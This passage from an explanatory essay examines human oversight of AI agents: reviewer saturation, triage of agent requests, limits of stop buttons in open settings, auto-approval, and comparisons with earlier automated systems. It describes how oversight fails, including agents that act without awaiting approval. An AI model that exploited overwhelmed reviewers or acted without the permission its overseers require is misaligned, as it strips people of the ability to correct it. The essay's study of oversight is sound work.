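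A person has no more capacity to answer 70 questions from agents than to answer 50. Warning signs, such as a rising error rate, may not appear until later, when the quickest way to clear the queue is to approve everything in it. Agents that do not wait for an answer make the problem worse, but less visibly, because they have already moved on when the person replies.

The order in which agents' questions reach a person also matters. One engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who report with equal alarm that they need a juice box opened and that they have cut a finger. An emergency department copes with more patients than it can see at once because a nurse sorts them by urgency. Agents that sorted their own requests well would let one person oversee more of them, but someone would have to check the sorting, since an urgent request wrongly placed low on the list would look like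 any other low-priority request.

Reid and colleagues describe saturation as a risk but do not measure how often it occurs. Their main concern is who can act when something goes wrong. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. When several companies' agents operate in a shared marketplace, each company can stop only its own and must rely on common rules for the rest. On the open internet there may be no common rules and nobody in charge. Adding overseers inside one company does little about a failure that arises between its agents and someone else's.

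### Where the comparison with earlier systems breaks down

Agents are in some respects harder to oversee than anything in the earlier record, partly because volume can rise much faster. TikTok's audience in the EU grew by a quarter in two years, while commits per engineer at Anthropic grew fivefold in less than one. An organisation that takes six months to recruit and train a reviewer could keep up with growth like TikTok's, but not with a fivefold increase in under a year.

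Outcomes are also harder to observe outside software, though a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. Reid and colleagues give law as an example of work where only a qualified practitioner can tell whether the result is right, and long-term planning as an example where there is no correct answer to compare against. In such fields a company has to pay experts to read individual pieces of work, and each new agent can add to the number they have to read.

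A stop button is also less effective for AI agents than for trading algorithms. Knight Capital could have ended its losses by switching off its router. Trading firms' algorithms also interact with one another, but they do so on exchanges that impose limits on all of them, and the open internet has no equivalent.

In other respects the earlier record is too pessimistic a guide to AI agents. An agent that needs permission stops until it gets it, whereas a post appears on Instagram whether or not a moderator is at work, and Robodebt's letters went out whether or not anyone could answer the phone. When agents have to wait, people's attention limits the number of decisions, so oversight labour can't fall behind. The 80 per cent waiting time at Anthropic is an example. This limit disappears when the user turns on automatic approval, so the choice of setting affects the elasticity more than the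 number of staff does.

Agents also leave better records than most earlier automated systems. OpenAI's monitor had access to entire sessions, while JPMorgan's surveillance system was missing billions of orders and Cigna's doctors reportedly never opened the patient's file. A reviewer with time to read an agent's records therefore has far more evidence of why it acted as it did. Mistakes are often easy to undo, too. Anthropic found in early 2026 that most agent actions on its public interface were low-risk and reversible, although it also saw agents coming into use in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity.

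The user who oversees an agent often bears the consequences of its mistakes. A programmer whose agent breaks a program has to repair it, and so has a reason to check the agent's work, much like a trading firm that stands to lose its own money. Officials in Michigan had no such reason to doubt their software. The incentive disappears when a company uses agents to answer customers, assess claims or screen applicants, because wrong decisions then harm people who didn't choose the approval setting and can't see the log.
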